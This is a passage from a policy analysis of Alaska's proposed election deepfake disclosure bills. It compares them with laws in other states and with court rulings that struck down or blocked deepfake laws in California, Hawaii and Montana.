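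| Messages covered | Those identifying a candidate or proposition | Those identifying a candidate or party that can only be read as urging a vote for or against a candidate |
| State of mind | Knows or should know of the deepfake | Knows, and intends to influence an election |
| Who is liable | Makers, people who hire them, people who remove labels | The same, plus people who knowingly distribute the fake |
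| Who can sue | A candidate or proposition group with damages | Any individual harmed |
| Label | 14 words | 5 words, such as "This video has been manipulated" |
| Satire | Outside the section | A defence to a lawsuit |

Intent to influence an election is a fairly weak limit because nearly every campaign advertisement has that purpose, including the candidate's translated speech. The test would have given more protection to jokes among friends than to campaigns.

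The requirement that a message urge a vote for or against a candidate was much stricter. A cloned voice telling a candidate's supporters to stay at home does not clearly do so, and SB 64 did not list telephone calls among the media it covered. SB 64 would therefore probably not have covered a robocall like New Hampshire's in a state election, while SB 2 would have. Cronk's aide Dave Stancliff cited a 2024 advertisement in Alaska in which President Biden appeared to speak about a Fairbanks tax issue. If that issue was on a local ballot, SB 2 might have covered the advertisement because it concerned a proposition, but SB 64 did not cover propositions.

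SB 64's definition of synthetic media joined its tests with "and", which excluded faithful translations but may have left a loophole. The second test compares the fake with the "unaltered, original version", and a wholly invented recording has no original. The maker of such a recording could have argued that it was not synthetic media, even though someone who changed one word of a real speech would have been liable. Hughes's definition avoided this problem by using "or".

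SB 64's label was less of a burden for radio advertisers, since reading it at the start and end of a 30-second ad would have taken about 4 seconds. The on-screen label was more demanding because it had to be at least as large as the largest other text.

Cronk's bills also protected Internet platforms and broadcasters that carried other people's messages, unless they removed a label. At the first Senate hearing on HB 358, Senator Jesse Kiehl asked why a station that knowingly aired an unlabelled deepfake should escape liability, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes of 11 May 2024. Robert Ballinger, a House aide who had done most of the drafting, saw no reason the committee could not change this, and said much of the language came from the trade group TechNet. The committee did not change it. Kawasaki had made the same objection to Hughes's bill less than three weeks earlier,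 and that did not lead to a change either.

### Satire, damages and the cost of suing

The version of HB 358 that reached the Senate had no exception for satire. Ballinger told Senator Löki Tobin that satire made purely for humour would be lawful, but satire intended to influence an election would need a disclosure. Matt Claman, the committee's chair, doubted that anyone could separate the two. He said late-night comedians constantly joke about candidates, and it is hard to argue that this never affects elections. Ballinger replied that the First Amendment would protect the comedians.

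Two days later, the committee made satire and parody a defence and excluded minor edits that leave the meaning unchanged, as the Alaska State Legislature's minutes of 13 May show. SB 2's exemption was slightly broader because it took satire out of the section altogether. Neither text defined satire.

Claman also questioned how a losing candidate would prove damages. He imagined that Kiehl, a former legislative aide, lost an election after a deepfake appeared late in the campaign and then returned to a better-paid staff job. The publisher could admit everything and argue that Kiehl had lost no money. Ballinger called this a legitimate concern. Senator James Kaufman described a real case, in which an opponent had published a picture of him throwing money around in a black three-piece suit that he did not own. Claman thought the bill would probably let Kaufman sue, but that economic damages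 would be hard to show because the oil industry pays better than the legislature. Kaufman answered that the picture could still have damaged his reputation.

This problem was worse in Hughes's bill, SB 2, which required a candidate to be "suffering damages" even to seek an injunction. A candidate who is still campaigning has not yet lost anything easy to measure. HB 358, by contrast, gave a remedy to people who were "harmed", which could include harm to reputation, and its defamation measure presumed such harm.

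SB 2 also limited compensation to damages suffered "as a result of the violation", and the violation was the missing label. A candidate would arguably have had to prove that the deepfake would have done less harm with a label. That would have required good evidence about how labels affect voters, as well as evidence that the deepfake had changed votes. A fixed sum for each violation, and injunctions that did not depend on damages, would have avoided most of these problems of proof.

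Claman also asked whether only people with substantial resources could sue, since a case might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ballinger largely agreed. He expected lawyers to charge by the hour, except perhaps in a race for governor, where the damages might be large enough for them to work for a share of the award. Tobin worried about school board and city council members and said she could not afford to pursue the Russian government or TikTok. She preferred to add criminal penalties, as Florida had done.

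The same objection applies to SB 2. Full attorney fees would have helped a candidate who won against a defendant able to pay, but she would first have had to finance the case. The original SB 177 would have let her complain to the Alaska Public Offices Commission instead. Ballinger answered that the threat of a lawsuit would deter people, as defamation law does. That seems plausible for an established campaign with money and a reputation to lose, but much less so for an anonymous group formed a month before the vote.

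### How the synthetic-media section left SB 64

Legislators twice attached Cronk's proposal to a larger election bill. On 15 May 2024, two days after HB 358 left Judiciary, the title of the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate CS for CS for House Bill No. 129(FIN) am S* (2024) included both of that bill's subjects. The Alaska State Legislature's *Amendment* (2024), from the same day, proposes a sentence protecting the developers of AI tools, and the same sentence appears in SB 64. HB 129 did not become law; Ballotpedia's *Dunleavy vetoed both election bills the Alaska Legislature passed* (2026) counts no election bills enacted in 2024.

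SB 64 was the second attempt. The Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill 64 Election Reform*, a statement from Wielechowski's committee, promoted a ban on undisclosed deepfakes alongside changes to absentee voting and voter rolls. According to BillTrack50, the bill went to the House on 12 May 2025 with the synthetic-media section in it. Neither SB 2 nor SB 33 moved again that spring, probably because the Senate had already approved a deepfake rule.

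The House then appears to have removed it. The Alaska State Legislature's *House CS for CS for Senate Bill No. 64(FIN) am* (2026), a House Finance Committee draft of 28 January 2026, renumbers old section 44 as section 28 and old section 53 as section 29. The sections between them, including the one on synthetic media, get no new numbers. Provisions on ballot drop boxes, campaign signs and cybersecurity also disappeared, which suggests that the committee was trimming a long bill rather than objecting to deepfake regulation in particular. The final text, the Alaska State Legislature's *Enrolled SB 64* (2026), does not mention synthetic media in its title or sections.

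The veto of SB 64 therefore did not block a deepfake law. The House passed the bill 23–16 and the Senate 16–4 in March 2026, a combined 39 to 20. Governor Dunleavy vetoed it at the end of April (on 29 April according to Ballotpedia, though BillTrack50 lists the veto under 1 May). On 4 May legislators voted 38–22 to override him, two short of the 40 votes they needed. Cronk voted for the override. In July Dunleavy also vetoed HB 16, but that bill concerned campaign contributions (Stone, 2026, *Dunleavy vetoes limits on campaign donations*).

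Hughes had resigned in November 2025, two months before the House draft dropped the section she had been willing to leave to others. Her absence left SB 2 without a sponsor to revive it when it might have been useful again, but this probably did not decide the outcome. Cronk was still in the Senate and led its minority, and PRIA's *Synthetic Media* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows no action on his SB 33 after the hearing it shared with SB 2.

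## Similar laws in other states and how courts have treated them

Alaska is one of 19 states without a law on election deepfakes. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some deepfakes even when labelled. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) gave the same total on election day, 3 November. Public Citizen's tracker lists enacted bills in 33 states, or 31 without Hawaii, where a court struck down the law, and Massachusetts, where the law expired in 2025. By the tracker's dates, only California, Texas, Minnesota, Washington and Michigan had enacted such laws when Hughes filed SB 177.

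Louisiana's law of June 2026 is a disclosure law, so a campaign can broadcast a fabricated video confession as long as it includes the required warning. If an advertisement without the warning damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, the penalty can be a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison or both. Maryland's law, in force since 1 June 2026, can punish the same video with up to five years in prison, even if it carries a warning. But prosecutors must prove that the maker acted knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing votes, and caused or intended harm to a voter or a ballot petition.

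### Five statutes compared with SB 2

Washington's terms in the table below come from the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 29B.35.010*, and Florida's come from the Florida Senate's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024) and Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 106.145*. WashU Law's *Political Media* describes Minnesota's ban. The California entry is AB 2839, a 2024 law that a federal judge has since struck down.

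| | What it covers | Time window | Label | Satire | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 2 | Deepfakes relating to a candidate or proposition, if the maker knows or should know | None | 14 words | Exempt | Lawsuits by candidates or proposition groups with damages |
| Washington | Synthetic media altering a candidate's appearance, action or speech | 60 days | "This (image/video/audio) has been manipulated" | No exemption | Lawsuits by the depicted candidate |
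| Florida | Generative AI showing a real person in an invented act, with intent to injure a candidate or deceive about a ballot issue | None | States that generative AI made all or part of it | No exemption | A misdemeanor; anyone may complain to the elections commission |
| Minnesota | Unauthorized deepfakes of candidates, with intent to injure them or influence the election | Set periods before conventions and elections | No label makes them lawful | No exemption | Criminal penalties and injunctions |
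| Montana | AI deepfakes of a candidate or party, with intent to injure its reputation or deceive a voter | 60 days | States that the content "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful" | Exempt | Complaints to a state commissioner; civil and criminal penalties |
| California (AB 2839) | Digitally altered content that falsely appears authentic and is likely to do harm | 120 days before an election, sometimes until 60 days after | Allowed only satire and candidates' deepfakes of themselves | Exempt if labelled | Lawsuits by any recipient, among others |

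SB 2 was broader than any of the other disclosure laws in the table. Florida's and Montana's laws require intent to injure or deceive and cover only AI, while SB 2 had no intent test and covered any computational technique. Washington's law also has no test of intent to injure, but it protects only candidates whose own image or voice someone has altered, and only close to an election. SB 2 applied all year and covered fakes of people who were not candidates.

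SB 2 had weaker enforcement than most similar laws, with no fine, no criminal penalty and no agency to take complaints. In Florida, any voter who spots an unlabelled fake can file a complaint, and the elections commission must provide an expedited hearing. Washington's law is the closest match because it also relies on private lawsuits, but it lets a depicted candidate seek an injunction without first "suffering damages", a condition SB 2 imposed.

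### The Montana ruling on a disclosure law

Witnesses in Juneau had told senators that a disclosure rule was safer in court than a ban. The R Street Institute took much the same view after a judge first blocked AB 2839, which it described as a move from disclosure to general prohibition. It thought the decision left the bans in Texas and Minnesota vulnerable to legal challenge. A case in Montana, which is in the same federal appeals circuit as Alaska, the Ninth, has since tested a disclosure law.

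Montana's legislature passed SB 25 in 2025. The law applies for the 60 days before an election or, the plaintiffs' lawyers say, before voting begins. During that period, campaigns must put a disclaimer on AI content that depicts a candidate or party and is meant to damage its reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Hughes's original SB 177 used almost the same words.

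Accountability in State Government is an independent political committee in Montana whose treasurer, Dan Bartel, is a former Republican legislator. The committee sent voters mailers that used AI-altered pictures of state legislators to criticise their voting records. Some showed candidates with pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, a comment on a vote to raise gas taxes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). The institute represents Bartel and the committee.

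Three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, whose office wrote to tell the committee it was investigating. One of the candidates, Carlson, said the mailer was false and its sender had broken the law, according to *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, a Daily Montanan story published by Kiowa County Press. Bartel and the committee sued on 6 May 2026. They objected to the penalties and also to the disclaimer itself, because it made them attach the state's description to their own political message.

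State senator Janet Ellis, a Democrat who sponsored Montana's law, defended it the same way Hughes's witnesses had defended SB 177. "It just requires disclosure," she said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*.

On 20 August, the day before the hearing, Gallus declared that the pictures were satire, which the law exempts, and that he would dismiss all three complaints. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling. The state took four months from the first complaint to reach this conclusion, which Gallus said needed no further facts.

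Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction on 16 September. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page from lawyer Pamela Chestek's litigation tracker, summarises the judge's reasoning. Watters held that the plaintiffs could sue and that Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the dispute. She found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint. The state therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the law served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored.

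The choice of test was crucial. Nate Persily had relied on *Citizens United*, which sets an easier test for disclaimer rules than for bans. Watters applied strict scrutiny to a law that campaigns could satisfy by adding a disclaimer.

Watters found viewpoint discrimination in Montana's law even though it contained the words "or otherwise deceive a voter." The same words in SB 177, Hughes's first bill, had weakened the viewpoint objection to it, so her finding also bears on that bill.

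The order is preliminary, so Watters decided only that the plaintiffs would probably win. It protects only Bartel and his committee, because she followed *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 US Supreme Court decision that limits orders protecting people who have not sued. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the order stops the commissioner and the attorney general from enforcing the law against the committee's AI advertisements, including those planned for the November legislative races. Other Montana campaigns still had to follow the law. AI Challenge Watch's timeline ends with the injunction and lists no appeal. A Montana trial judge's ruling does not bind Alaska courts, though a judge there would probably read it closely.

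### Why judges rejected the California and Hawaii laws

The California cases began in September 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 that October and struck it down on 29 August 2025. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) reported that the final injunction, like the one in Montana, bars enforcement against the plaintiffs. Mendez found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. He accepted that election integrity was a compelling interest but held that the law was not the least restrictive way to protect it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

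Hawaii's law failed for similar reasons. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), it covered people who distributed deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless the media carried a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on 30 January 2026 in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she held Hawaii had not shown that teaching voters digital and political literacy would work less well than the law. Hawaii, like Alaska and Montana, is in the Ninth Circuit, so Park's ruling and the Montana order suggest that any Alaska disclosure bill could face a serious legal challenge.

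California's AB 2839 required on-screen label text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) also found that a label of that size would fill the whole screen of Kohls's video and drown out its message. At that stage, Mendez left in force the rule for audio-only recordings, which required a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and at least every two minutes.

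According to the later order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025), AB 2839 also required satirists to label their work as manipulated. Parody often works by letting the audience discover the joke, and a label gives it away. Mendez concluded that the law both censored and compelled speech.

Mendez also struck down AB 2655, a California law that made large online platforms responsible for dealing with deceptive election content. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally prevents states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban* reported that Mendez relied on Section 230 alone and did not decide the First Amendment arguments. Neither of his rulings concerned AB 2355, a narrower California law that requires political committees to label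 AI-generated advertisements.

Minnesota's ban remains enforceable, but this is weak evidence that it is constitutional. State representative Mary Franson asked for a preliminary injunction 16 months after the law passed. On 9 February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit held that the delay undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The lawsuit continued.

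Another disclosure law is under challenge in New Mexico. In its *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed in August, the website The Babylon Bee asked a federal court to stop the State Ethics Commission from enforcing a law that requires a disclaimer in the state's wording on deceptive political advertisements.

### The case for these laws

The judges who ruled against the states accepted that deepfakes could be dangerous. According to The Washington Times (2025), Mendez wrote that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity" but that governments could not remove them by censorship. California had argued that the deepfakes it regulated were lies causing "specific tangible harms" and therefore outside the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. That argument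 is strongest for a cloned voice that gives voters the wrong election date. It is weaker for a doctored picture that exaggerates a legislator's record, since the Supreme Court has refused to treat statements as unprotected merely because they are false.

The states have a better argument about timing. The usual answer to false speech is more speech, but Public Citizen points out that a deepfake released hours before an election leaves no time to debunk it. A label could identify the recording as fake, at least if the maker obeyed the law, while Park's alternative, a literacy campaign, would only make voters more sceptical in general.

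There is also some evidence that labels work. In a 2025 study of 7,579 Americans, described in the Kansas Press Association article, people who saw warnings on misleading AI-generated images were less likely to believe the posts' claims. Labels that only identified an image as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share it. Another study found that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. A state could cite these results to defend labels on deceptive fakes. But they also suggest that labelling harmless material, as SB 2 would often have required, can make people believe it less.

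### How SB 2 might have fared

SB 2 regulated messages about candidates and ballot propositions, so a judge who agreed with Watters would probably treat it as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Alaska would argue, reasonably, that the bill banned no message and should be reviewed under *Citizens United*, but Montana could make the same argument about its own law.

SB 2 looks less vulnerable to a claim of viewpoint discrimination than the laws in Montana and California. It had no intent test, so it placed the same duty on a candidate's supporters and opponents. Hughes's 2024 rewrite therefore removed one of the two faults that Watters found in Montana's law.

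SB 2 was more poorly tailored than the Montana and Hawaii laws. It covered harmless deepfakes as well as deceptive ones, applied all year, and included people who should have known about a deepfake but did not. Courts ruled against Montana's law despite its 60-day window and intent test, and against Hawaii's despite its recklessness standard. Alaska would have had to defend a broader law with none of those limits. The hearing record would not have helped, since Spence Purnell had told the committee in 2025 that he put more faith in teaching people to evaluate what they see.

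SB 2's definition of a deepfake has a similar weakness. Powers Gardner and Cleland argue that a narrow definition of AI lets bad actors avoid the law by switching tools, while a broad one risks covering ordinary photo editing. Hughes's bill covered any computational technique, which avoided the first problem but increased the risk of the second.

The satire exemption is among SB 2's safer parts because, unlike AB 2839, it did not require satire to carry a label. But Montana's law also exempted satire, and Bartel's committee still faced three complaints before the state agreed that the exemption applied. Under SB 2, the pride-flag mailers could well have counted as deepfakes if the pictures looked real. The targeted candidates could then have sued, and the committee would have had to persuade a judge that the mailers were satire or risk paying damages and full attorney fees.

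SB 2's on-screen label requirement would probably have survived the objection to California's, because it required "easily discernible" text and set no minimum size. SB 64, the rival bill, required a label at least as large as any other text, which is very close to the rule that Mendez rejected.

The spoken label is harder to judge. SB 2 used the same schedule as the California audio rule that Mendez left in force in 2024, and Washington also uses that schedule, according to *New Washington law regulates deepfakes and synthetic media in campaigns*. But Hughes's 14-word statement would have taken up more than a third of a 30-second radio advertisement. Washington's label has five words, and Florida requires only one reading, at the beginning or the end. Given these examples, Alaska would have struggled to show that it needed both the longer text and the repetition.

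The news exemption could also have caused legal problems because it left out newspapers and news websites. Mendez and Park both objected to laws that treated speakers differently. Extending the exemption to all news organisations would have easily fixed this.

Section 230 would have been much less of a problem for SB 2 than it was in California, because the bill put the duty to label on people who made a communication or hired someone to make it. It did not require platforms to find or remove anything.

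The bill's weak enforcement would have helped it in court in some respects. SB 2 carried no jail penalty, and only candidates and proposition groups that had suffered damages could sue, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient sue. But SB 2's injunction would "prohibit dissemination" of the communication, and the bill did not say that the speaker could add the label and continue. Courts are especially wary of orders that stop speech before it reaches an audience, so a judge would probably have wanted to limit the injunction to unlabelled copies.

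Private enforcement would also have made the law harder to challenge in advance. Bartel could sue the Montana officials who might have punished his committee, but no Alaska official would have enforced SB 2's deepfake section. A similar committee in Alaska would probably have had nobody to sue. It would have had to publish its mailers, wait for a candidate to sue and then raise the First Amendment as a defence.
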